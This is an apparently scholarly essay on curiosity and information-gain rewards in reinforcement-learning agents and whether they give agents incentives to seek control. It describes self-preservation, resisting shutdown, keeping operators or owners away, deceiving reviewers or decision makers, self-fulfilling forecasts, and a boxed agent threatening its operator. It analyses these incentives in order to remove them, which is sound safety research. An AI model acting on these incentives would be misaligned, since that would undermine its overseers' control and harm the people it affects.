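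The experiment also doesn't test a reward for information about fixed laws. A separate policy received such a reward, estimated from disagreement among seven versions of the world model, but it was used only to collect training data for the model. The paper doesn't report whether that policy disturbed the particles, the box or the monsters.

### The noisy television

An agent that watches a monster for the whole episode has failed if its designer wanted it to explore. It keeps learning where the monster is, but that information is out of date a moment later. This is a form of the noisy-television problem, in which some curious agents are drawn to endless static.

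The problem is nearly as old as curiosity rewards. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991, which first used prediction error as a reward and soon afterwards proposed rewarding reductions in that error instead. Prediction error remained popular because it is simple and often works. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including the Atari games. The agents played surprisingly well without being given the score.

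That result illustrates how an agent can become skilled at a game through a reward that isn't based on skill. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward and the designers' scores agreed closely in many games, probably because players reach new scenes by surviving and advancing, while losing sends them back to an opening they have seen many times. The agents therefore had an instrumental incentive to stay alive. This agreement may not hold elsewhere, because games are built so that progress brings novelty.

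One proposed solution to the noisy television problem was to compute the prediction error only over features of the scene that the agent's actions can affect, so that the agent would get no reward for watching static on a screen it couldn't control. Burda and colleagues showed the weakness of this solution by giving the agent a remote control. Once a button press could change the picture unpredictably, the noise counted as something the agent affected, and the agent was vulnerable to it again.

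The remote control matters more here than the ordinary television, which the agent only watches. With the remote, the agent produces the randomness that it is then rewarded for failing to predict, like the agent that kicks a resting ball. A filter designed to make curiosity more efficient also directed it towards things the agent could control.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Some theorists have studied what an ideal learner would do if knowledge were its only goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its whole world as well as possible. It plans its actions to learn which of many hypotheses about the world is true.

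There are two ways to write the reward for such an agent. Let w be the probability that the agent gives to a hypothesis ν, and let ν(e) be the probability that this hypothesis gives to an observation e. The agent's overall probability for e is then

ξ(e) = Σ w ν(e)

An entropy-seeking agent's reward is either −ξ(e) or −log ξ(e), so it rises as ξ(e) falls. An information-seeking agent's reward is the decrease in the entropy of w, which is the information gained about fixed laws.

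If every hypothesis is deterministic, each ν(e) is 0 or 1. An observation can then be improbable only because some hypotheses with weight in w predicted something else, and seeing it rules them out. Both rewards therefore lead to learning. In a world with chance events, an observation can be improbable even to an agent that knows every law. A tile that shows one of 256 symbols uniformly at random gives an entropy-seeking agent a reward of log₂ 256 = 8 bits at every step, while exploring a new corner might give it 1 bit once. The information-seeking agent gets no reward from the tile once it knows that the symbols are random.

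*AIXIJS*, a master's thesis (Aslanides, 2016), presents small working versions of these agents. In one demonstration, each agent started beside such a noisy tile in a 10 × 10 maze. Both entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and stayed to watch the tile, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze.

A second test had a dispenser but no special noise tile. The dispenser paid out on 75% of the steps an agent spent on it. The knowledge-seeking agents got no reward from the payouts themselves. The figures below are the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

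| Agent | Knows the maze, seeks the dispenser | Must also learn the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, −ξ(e) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, −log ξ(e) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When the dispenser's location was the only unknown, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser, and it wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only source of randomness left in the maze. They even collected more payouts than an agent built to maximise them, which Aslanides could not explain. Anyone who saw only their behaviour would have concluded that they were seeking the payouts.

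*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the shorter published account by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes an information-seeking agent that found the dispenser early by chance, ignored it and discovered more than 90% of a maze. So this reward can keep an agent from being distracted by either the noisy television or an irrelevant prize. But the agents could only walk or stand still. Because they couldn't alter the maze, the tests don't show whether an information-seeking agent would have done so to learn more.

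*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows theoretically that its information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so such an agent may not need to try everything. For example, an agent that understands how bullets work can predict what a shot will do without firing one. But if its hypotheses still disagree about the outcome, firing would be informative. A reward for learning fixed laws may therefore encourage a harmful experiment only once, but that one experiment could do permanent harm.

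Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense for a learner, because once trapped it would miss whatever it could have found outside. It also means that the agent prefers to keep its options open, even though it isn't explicitly rewarded for doing so.

Whether these agents resist deceiving themselves depends on the same distinction between noise and information. The prediction-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau analysed uses the "delusion box" to overwrite its sensory input, which in effect puts it in a dark room. But it needs to look outside to notice threats to its code, and every look risks a prediction error.

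The knowledge-seeking agent in that paper is entropy-seeking. The argument that it has no lasting use for the box also assumes that the agent is optimal and already knows its true environment, and that the box runs a program the agent wrote. If the box could draw on real randomness, it would presumably work like the noisy tile, and the agent would have a reason to fill its own senses with noise. An information-seeking agent should still have no use for the box, so it is the safer of the two for this purpose, though Ring and Orseau did not analyse it.

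### What happens when learning is dangerous

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tests information gain and empowerment in a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava. Stepping on ice moves the agent unpredictably, and falling into lava ends the episode. The agents start in a corner, and the way out runs between walls and lava.

The first set of agents kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Over 10,000 steps, repeated in five rounds, the agent rewarded for information gain explored the most, but it often risked death because it kept trying to work out how the ice behaved and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

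A small calculation shows why the ice remains attractive. Suppose a step has just two outcomes, slipping or not, and the agent initially considers every probability of slipping from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its first step on the ice gives it 0.28 bits of information about that probability, and its hundredth gives about 0.007 bits. That is still more than the agent can expect from floor it has already learned completely.

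This recklessness seems to conflict with the proof that an information-seeking agent avoids traps. The results probably differ because death in the grid only ended an episode, after which the agent could start again with its table intact. The ideal agent has a single life, so being trapped would prevent it from learning anything more. If so, whether a curious agent protects itself depends both on its reward and on what happens to its learning when it is switched off.

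The second set of agents learned a neural world model from images. In a grid with randomly moving walls, the information-gain agent watched the walls and made little progress. Mantiuk and colleagues treat this as a practical failure of information gain, which in theory should ignore noise. But to save computation, they calculated the reward for these agents differently, as the divergence between the model's estimate of the state after seeing an image and its prediction before seeing it. Rhinehart and colleagues used essentially the same reward for information about the current state. This reward favors unpredictable movement even when estimated perfectly, so the result reflects the choice of target more than a flaw in the theory.

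Anyone assessing the agent would therefore need to look at the reward's formula, because a designer's description of the reward as "information gain" isn't enough to predict how the agent will behave.

### The temptation to reward control as well

When Mantiuk and colleagues tested the image-based agents on new tasks, curiosity rewards had prepared them best in predictable grids, and empowerment, which rewards control, had prepared them best in random ones. Combinations of the two generally did at least as well as either alone. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants curiosity without a reward for control, because a designer who cares only about performance and avoiding accidents would have a good reason to add empowerment.

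An earlier experiment also found some benefit from such a term. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) started from the idea that an agent must model its environment to control it, so rewarding control might lead it to explore. Their agent trained two predictors of the next observation, only one of which received the action just taken as input. The reward was how much this input improved the prediction. They compared this agent with one rewarded for observations that were hard to compress, and with a baseline that had only the task reward.

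The researchers trained each agent ten times on each task. To get through three connected rooms, the baseline needed 6.7 million steps on average, the empowerment-inspired agent 670,000 and the curious agent 330,000. In a task with a key and two doors, the empowerment-inspired agent needed 210,000 steps, the baseline 250,000 and the curious agent 280,000. A third task showed no significant difference until the researchers removed one outlying run, after which the curious agent did best.

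Massari and colleagues' agents received the task reward throughout, so they could have had a reason besides empowerment to leave the first room. Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment agents had no such reward while exploring and stayed in or near their starting corner. The two findings are compatible if a reward for control helps an agent that already has another reason to leave its starting area. Massari and colleagues rely on several approximations to connect their formula with true empowerment, and they call their evidence preliminary. Keller and colleagues, whose comparison favoured curiosity, found that many control-based rewards gave no advantage over random exploration in the crafting game. A reward for control therefore doesn't look necessary for exploration, though it may sometimes be useful.

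### Robots

Recent work on robots shows that curiosity speeds up learning, but the usual measures of its benefits would not reveal unnecessary interference. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots without curiosity eventually succeeded on 80.8% of attempts, after twice as much training as the fully curious robots received. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), simulated robot arms learned faster and reconstructed images more accurately when the world model's prediction error was added to a purely visual curiosity reward. A robot could do well on any of these measures whether it disturbed its surroundings a little or a lot.

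Language-model agents offer even less evidence. As Amayuelas and colleagues argued, most of them are not curious in the relevant sense, so they have no curiosity rewards whose effects could be compared.

Robots may also find it harder to learn by watching than the agents in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments did. *Learning What Matters* (2026) discusses robots that explore to reduce their uncertainty about parameters, the unknown numbers in a model, such as an object's mass. A camera can't show how heavy an untouched kettle is, so a robot rewarded for learning the kettle's mass has to push or lift it, or see somebody else do so. A few pushes may be enough, after which the reward gives the robot no reason to touch the kettle again.

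## Can the incentive to influence the world be removed from the reward?

A robot that has to lift a kettle to learn its mass may also have a reason to keep the kettle's owner away, and its designer would rather not reward that. The designer could keep the reward for learning, rather than search for a better target, and leave out whatever the robot gains through unwanted kinds of influence. This requires knowing which kinds of influence a reward encourages.

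### Finding the incentive in a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) identify these influences with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for every click. Its choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the reader's opinions. If emotional readers click more predictably, the system can earn more reward by making readers emotional.

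The paper defines an instrumental control incentive to capture this. Suppose the agent acts optimally. Leave its action as it is, but give one variable, X, the value it would have had under some other action d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes the expected reward, whichever optimal policy it follows:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to U, the agent's total reward. If there is no such path, the agent can't gain anything through X, however strong the effects are. A path means that the incentive exists for some effect strengths, but perhaps not for the real ones, so the test can rule out an incentive but can't show that one is present or how strong it is. The test also depends on the arrows being drawn correctly. The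 theorem covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

Researchers still use these tools. *MONA* (2025) applies the test to agents that optimise one step at a time, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

### The test applied to a curious agent

Everitt and colleagues work through examples about recommendations and university grades, but none about curiosity. The following application of their test to curiosity is not a published result.

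The robot on the building site can learn 3 bits about the rock from surface samples and 5 more with a drill.

1. The layout of the rock affects the samples, the samples affect the robot's beliefs, and the beliefs determine its reward. But no arrow leads from the robot's decision to the layout, which was settled long before the robot arrived. The robot therefore has no incentive to change it.
2. An arrow does lead from the decision to the drill, because the robot can fetch it. The drill affects the samples and so the reward. With the drill, the robot can expect 8 bits. If we keep everything else the same but put the drill where it would have been had the robot stayed still, the robot can expect only 3. The two figures differ, so the robot has an incentive to control the drill.
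3. The same reasoning applies to anything else that the robot can affect and that affects what it learns.

| Variable | Can the robot affect it? | Does it affect what the robot learns? | Is an incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the rock | No | Yes | No |
| The drill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the fenced-off corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ground it digs up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
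| The manager's decision to take the drill back | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mud on the office floor | Yes | No | No |

A law of nature belongs in the same row of the table as the layout. An agent can't change gravity, but it can drop objects within reach to learn how gravity works. Rewarding an agent for knowing fixed laws removes its incentive to alter what it is rewarded for knowing, but not its incentive to control the means of finding out. If the agent is instead rewarded for knowing a current state, such as the order of a pack of cards, it can also change that state, so the first "No" in the table becomes a "Yes".

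The robot gains nothing from either a dirty floor or a clean one, so it may leave mud everywhere. This is a limit of the whole approach.

The robot's observations and beliefs also lie on a path from its decision to its reward. They have to, because a reward for learning must depend on what the robot observes. A designer can therefore cut only some of the paths.

### Cutting a path out of the reward

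For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the reader would make with their original opinions, so that the system gains no reward by changing those opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method.

The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political opinions are an example. The designer then chooses a default action, such as doing nothing. An action's score is the reward the agent would get if it took that action but the delicate part developed as it would have under the default, so the score leaves out any effect the action has on the delicate part.

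In the first test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it still makes use of changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

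Their second test simulates recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Three versions of the method all reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But some drift remained. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. The method makes an agent safe only if Z is stable, meaning that it comes to no harm when nobody is trying to influence it.

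The method works well against a curious agent that tampers with what it studies. If the order of the cards is delicate and the default is to leave the pack alone, the agent's score is calculated as if the cards were still in the old order, however often it shuffles them. The agent already knows that order, so looking again adds nothing to its score. Nothing of value is lost in this case, because nobody needed to know the new order.

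It can also remove the robot's reason to hide the drill. Suppose the manager has lent the robot the drill until noon, and would collect it then if the robot did nothing unusual. If possession of the drill is delicate, holes drilled before noon earn up to 5 bits and later ones earn nothing, because the score is calculated as if the drill had been returned.

These scores are hard to calculate because, beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure them without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute them in simulation. A rough estimate of Z still removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action being scored. A curious agent would naturally use its world model as the simulator, but that model is least reliable in the unfamiliar places that attract the agent, and the agent's own actions retrain it. A designer would do better to take the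 default for Z from another source, or to record Z at the start and assume it doesn't change.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different problem. An agent that has to learn what its reward is while acting to earn it may try to influence what it learns.

In one example, the agent is a child who asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes their answer as its goal. In a small grid, reaching the money gives a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gives a doctor 1, and every step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, its reward is the average of the banker's and the doctor's, so going straight to the money gives it 4.9. If it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking and takes the money. Under the reward its parents would have chosen,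 it gets −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right answer depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If instead it is told to maximise the reward that somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

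They don't discuss curiosity rewards, but a curious agent already meets their standard if it has consistent Bayesian beliefs about something fixed. The robot gives each of 256 layouts a probability of 1/256. Suppose the surface samples narrow the layouts down to 32. Any particular layout has a 1/8 chance of being among them, and its probability would then be 1/32, so its average probability after sampling is 1/8 × 1/32 = 1/256. If the robot drills too, that layout has a 1/256 chance of becoming certain, and the average is again 1/256. Nothing the robot does can shift its beliefs, on average, towards a conclusion it favours.

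But drilling still leaves the agent 5 bits more certain, and it is rewarded for certainty, whatever it concludes. An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from choosing what it will find out, but the agent can still seek the means to find out, so its incentive to get the drill is as strong as before.

The envelope trick is more useful when the agent studies a changing state. A designer could reward information about the order the pack would have been in at noon if nobody had switched the agent on. Shuffling would then earn nothing and would destroy evidence. (The agent would have a reason to keep other people away from the pack between noon and its first look.)

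Musk's argument about a curious AI and humanity would have been stronger with the condition "when left alone", and the same trick makes that condition precise. An agent rewarded for learning how people would have lived without it gains nothing by changing their lives to make them more informative. It could still gain by watching them very closely. And nobody can check its conclusions by observing the world as it would have been without the agent, so the reward would again depend on a model.

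### What happens to a legitimate experiment

Both remedies work fairly well against tampering. Experiments are harder to handle because the agent learns from an experiment by causing a change.

In the example of the box with a button, the first press earned the agent 1 bit about the wiring. If we treat the door as delicate, with leaving the button alone as the default, the score is calculated as if the door stayed shut, as it would have without the press. The agent would see a shut door under either wiring, so the press earns 0 bits. Removing the agent's influence from the reward also removes the reward for everything the agent learned through that influence.

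Cutting more of the paths from the agent's actions to its score makes this worse, because turning a camera also changes what the agent observes. If the score ignored every effect of the agent's actions, all actions would get the same score, and the agent would have no more reason to look at the door than at the wall.

So the designer has to exempt some effects. Path-specific objectives allow this, because the designer chooses what counts as delicate. For the box, the designer could keep the path from the button through the door to the agent's camera, and cut the path through the box's owner. The agent then earns 1 bit for pressing the button and nothing for stopping the owner from carrying the box away. This seems to be what we wanted, and it works because somebody knew in advance that opening the door was harmless, and drew the door and the owner as separate variables.

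An exemption like this has drawbacks. Suppose the manager's decisions are delicate, so that the robot can't earn anything by talking the manager into a longer loan. It then can't earn anything by asking for a better drill either, because that request also works through the manager's decision. Somebody else would have to foresee what equipment it needed. Exempting drilling also doesn't make every hole safe, since the robot might learn a lot by drilling through a water main.

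### Who would list the approved experiments?

Farquhar and colleagues let the designers decide what is delicate, and call this a complicated ethical decision. They add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

A list of approved experiments written in advance can't include those that only make sense in light of what the agent later discovers, and in research those may be the most valuable. Reviewers could add them as the work goes on, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. Their warning concerns learned rewards, but a list of approved experiments is also part of the reward. If approving a new experiment lets the agent earn 5 bits, the agent has a reason to persuade the reviewers to approve it, and perhaps to avoid mentioning its risks.

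The designer could remove that path as well by counting only the approvals that the reviewers would have given without hearing from the agent. The agent would then have no reason to mislead them, but also no reason to explain a good idea. Perhaps the reviewers could read the agent's results and think of the next experiments themselves. This would keep people in charge of what the agent may disturb, but their imagination and time would limit progress, which is a serious drawback if the agent understands the subject better than they do.

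### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction from a curious agent's world model can change events even if the agent runs no experiment. This effect is now called performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that it can happen without anyone manipulating anything. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

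Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine trained only to be accurate. An intern notices that some forecasts come true because the machine makes them. For example, a prediction that stocks will rise can make them rise. Several different forecasts might each be self-fulfilling, and the machine would have to settle on one somehow. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers closer to what has been observed, and doesn't search for answers that would score well. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expects. The story doesn't settle which of them is right.

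The intern's worry is reasonable by the path test whenever a forecast can affect the event it predicts, because a path then runs from the forecast through the event to the accuracy score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) studies this incentive in a question-answering system.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a learning system has no special awareness of itself and would model its own forecasts like any other object in the world, so it wouldn't look for self-fulfilling ones. The post offered the prize for a clear account of how this could go wrong. Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models, and that a simple model would use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself.

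Lukas Finnveden seems to have found the source of the disagreement, which is whether the machine's forecasts can affect the outcomes they are scored against. They can't if the machine trains on a fixed set of past events. But if it issues forecasts to the world and trains on what happens next, self-fulfilling forecasts score well, and training will favour whatever produces them. John_Maxwell accepted that the second arrangement was closer to reinforcement learning and wasn't the design under discussion. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the first arrangement, which they call consequence-invariant training.

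Vanessa Kosoy added an example of a predictor that, like the random recommender, changes the world with no incentive to do so. It never searches for a forecast that would score well. In each round it forecasts A or B. If it forecasts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B otherwise. If it forecasts B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its forecasts have no effect, and picks each one at random in proportion to its estimated probability. If it forecasts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so its estimate for B rises and it forecasts B slightly more often. Eventually it forecasts B every time and is always right.

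Good accuracy figures wouldn't reveal that a predictor is influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that such a predictor can have perfectly calibrated probabilities yet explain none of the variation between cases.

One way to remove the incentive is to make forecasts conditional on what people do in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, which results in many cases, so neither forecast can be right. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

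That leaves the predictor some influence over which response people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains the problem with an example from earlier work. A decision maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expected score is −1 bit. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker takes the second. The expected score is then −0.81 bits, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The lie raises the predictor's expected score by 0.19 bits and halves the decision maker's chance of success.

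Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action raises all the scores equally before the subtraction, so no predictor benefits. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and the training also removed manipulation that models had learned earlier.

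This kind of scoring might suit a curious agent's world model, but it wouldn't work as a reward for choosing experiments. Suppose two robots share their rock samples, and each is rewarded only for learning more than the other. If they learn equally well from the same samples, drilling gives each of them 5 bits, so the reward is zero. Neither robot has a reason to steal the drill, or to use it when the manager hands it over.

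## Does a short planning horizon stop curiosity from favouring control?

A designer can also keep the curiosity reward and shorten the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards when choosing an action. Control usually takes time to gain and brings rewards later, so an agent that counts only the next few rewards has less reason to seek it. The agent may still seek control that it can gain quickly and that brings rewards within the horizon.

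### The key to the locked room

Suppose a robot's reward is the information it gains about the current state of a factory. Gauges beside the robot keep yielding 1 bit per step because the factory keeps changing. Better gauges in a locked room yield 10 bits per step. Fetching the key takes three steps, during which the robot learns nothing.

In an episode of T steps, staying at the shelf yields T bits. Fetching the key first yields 10 × (T − 3) bits, or nothing if the episode lasts three steps or fewer.

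| Steps in the episode | Stay at the shelf | Fetch the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 4 bits | 10 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 70 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 970 bits |

The key is worth fetching in any episode of four steps or more.

In an endless run, the horizon depends on the discount factor, γ. The shelf is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The room is worth 10γ³ + 10γ⁴ + … = 10γ³/(1 − γ), because its rewards start three steps later. The room is worth more if 10γ³ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.46.

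Engineers usually choose much higher discount factors. With a factor of 0.99, the robot would accept a delay of 229 steps to learn ten times as fast, and with 0.999 it would accept 2,301. Discounting also lets a large enough gain in information outweigh any delay. If the room yielded 1,000 bits per step, the discount factor needed for the robot to fetch the key would fall from 0.46 to 0.1. A fixed cut-off after three steps avoids this weakness, because the robot would ignore the key however much it could learn in the room.

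But a cut-off doesn't stop the robot from favouring control that is close at hand. If the key is one step away, a robot that counts three steps can expect 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 bits from picking it up and 3 bits from the shelf. If the door is already open, even a robot that counts a single step will walk in. If the manager then tries to shut the door, the robot has a reason to hold it open, provided it can read a gauge at the same time.

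### Two meanings of "episodic"

Researchers call curiosity "episodic" in two senses. In one, the agent adds up its rewards only to the end of the current episode. In the other, the agent judges how new something is by comparing it with a memory that the program wipes at the start of each episode.

Cutting off the agent's reward total limits its long-term plans. If the total covers only three steps, the robot has no reason to fetch the key, even if it could keep the key for the next episode. Wiping the agent's memory doesn't shorten its plans, and it lets the agent earn reward again for what it has already found.

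Suppose the agent with the box and the button opens the door once in each of 100 episodes, for a novelty reward of 1/√N. If its memory lasts across episodes, it earns 18.6 in total. If its memory is wiped after each episode, every opening earns 1, for a total of 100. Wiping the memory therefore prevents the decline in reward that would otherwise weaken a curious agent's incentive to keep its sources of control. If the reward total also carried over from one episode to the next, the agent would have a lasting reason to keep the box. It might even have a reason to end episodes early, once the novelty had worn off.

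*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the first sense of the word in Montezuma's Revenge. Its curiosity reward uses two neural networks. One, with random settings that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the reward. The error is large for unfamiliar images and falls as the agent sees more like them. The second network always kept what it had learned from one game to the next. The researchers varied whether the reward totals stopped at "game over".

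The researchers first trained agents on curiosity alone, without the game's score. Agents whose curiosity totals continued past the end of each game found more rooms and scored more points than agents whose totals stopped there. With a discount factor of 0.999, one of the runs with continuing totals found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms, and four out of five reached a best score of 6,700. When the researchers added the game's score as a second reward, agents with continuing totals still found more rooms, but by a smaller margin, and average scores were similar. With both rewards, raising the discount factor for curiosity from 0.99 to 0.999 to lengthen the planning horizon made the agent perform worse.

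Burda and colleagues explain the result with a player who tries a risky jump to reach a suspected secret room. If her reward total stops at "game over", she becomes too cautious, because by dying she would lose everything she might still have discovered. If the total continues into the next game, the only penalty for dying is the boredom of replaying the opening. So when the agent's death ends the episode, stopping the reward total there can give the agent *more* reason to protect itself during the episode. A designer who wants an agent that has no incentive to avoid being switched off would need episodes that end at a fixed time, whatever happens to the agent.

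The game also has a version of the locked room. The last room of the first level lies behind two doors. There are four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. It rarely did, even though its totals ran on, because saving keys earned it too little curiosity reward to make up for the points it gave up. This was in 2018, and an agent that plans better might well save them, so an agent that doesn't take a slow route to control may simply not have found it.

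Later agents used both kinds of memory at once. One design scores each state's novelty by comparing it with states stored during the current episode, then multiplies that score by a slower-changing one based on random network distillation. The agent keeps exploring within each episode and gets a larger reward for places it hasn't seen in any episode. Which memory works better seems to depend on how much the episodes have in common. If every episode has a new maze, a record of old mazes is of little use. The same design compares states by features that leave out what the agent can't control, which gives it the same bias towards control as the filter against noisy televisions.

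### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a physical barrier. They call their theoretical agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence and analyse it further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining reward in it is 0. The agent acts only to earn reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over, so leverage over the outside world is useless to it.

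The agent still has a reason to seek control inside the room. It loses the rest of its rewards if the door opens, so it has a reason to keep the operator from leaving early. A time limit on each episode restricts how long it could keep the operator there.

These rewards are for tasks, so the agent isn't curious in the usual sense. But it still has to explore, and it uses expected information gain to decide when:

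1. At the start of each episode, the agent estimates how many bits it would learn if a human mentor chose all the actions. These bits concern fixed facts, namely which model of the world is true and which policy the mentor follows.
2. The agent explores with probability min(1, η × expected information gain), where η is a constant.
3. If it explores, the mentor chooses every action in the episode. Otherwise, the agent chooses the actions that its most probable world model predicts will earn the most before the episode ends.

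For example, if η is 0.1 per bit, an expected gain of 3 bits gives the mentor a 30% chance of taking over, and 10 bits or more makes this certain. The agent never plans to increase its information gain, because making itself more or less ignorant would affect only who is in charge of later episodes, which lie beyond its horizon. A conventional curious agent would look for a drill because drilling is informative, whereas this one calls the mentor, who decides whether anybody should drill.

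Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent relies on its mentor less and less. If the agent explores with probability p in some episode, the rule above implies that it expects to learn at least p/η bits from the mentor if the mentor takes over. Since that happens with probability p, the expected gain for the episode is at least p²/η. The agent's expected gains can't add up to more than its initial uncertainty, H, so the sum of all the p² can't exceed ηH when averaged over the agent's initial beliefs. If H is 20 bits and η is 0.1, the sum is at most 2. On average, then, the probability of exploring can be 10% or more in at most 200 episodes. The limit is still finite in the real world, but it may be much higher because it depends on how unlikely the agent first thought the truth was.

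This means roughly that the probability falls faster than 1/√i by the i-th episode. The calls to the mentor may still never stop, because a probability of 1/i would satisfy the theorem but lead to infinitely many calls over an endless run. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

The proof that the agent loses interest in outside power depends on several assumptions:

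- The agent gives some initial probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. This requires so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the agent.
- The room lets no information out, and nobody tampers with the computer.
- Among sufficiently accurate world models, those in which the agent can affect its reward by way of the outside world use more memory than the true model.

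The last assumption addresses the risk that the agent might come to believe its reward is the number stored in the computer, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever altered the computer's memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. But under the first, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into having the stored number changed after he or she has left the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower initial probability to models that need a lot of memory during an episode, which favours models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. As they make this penalty more severe, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1.

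Their evidence for the memory assumption comes from ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the better entries on a public leaderboard. Larger environments generally went with larger networks. The widest layer had 20 units for a task with two state variables, and 1,600 for the hardest task with 24. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right. The assumption compares modelling a room and its surroundings with modelling the room alone, and results from ten unrelated tasks are weak evidence about that comparison.

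The theorem also doesn't cover the agent's early behaviour. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. That is plausible but not proven. They also consider whether the agent might threaten outside harm to extract a high reward. Because the agent can act outside only through the operator, they argue that he could defeat any threat by doing nothing after he leaves, but an operator can't do nothing for very long.

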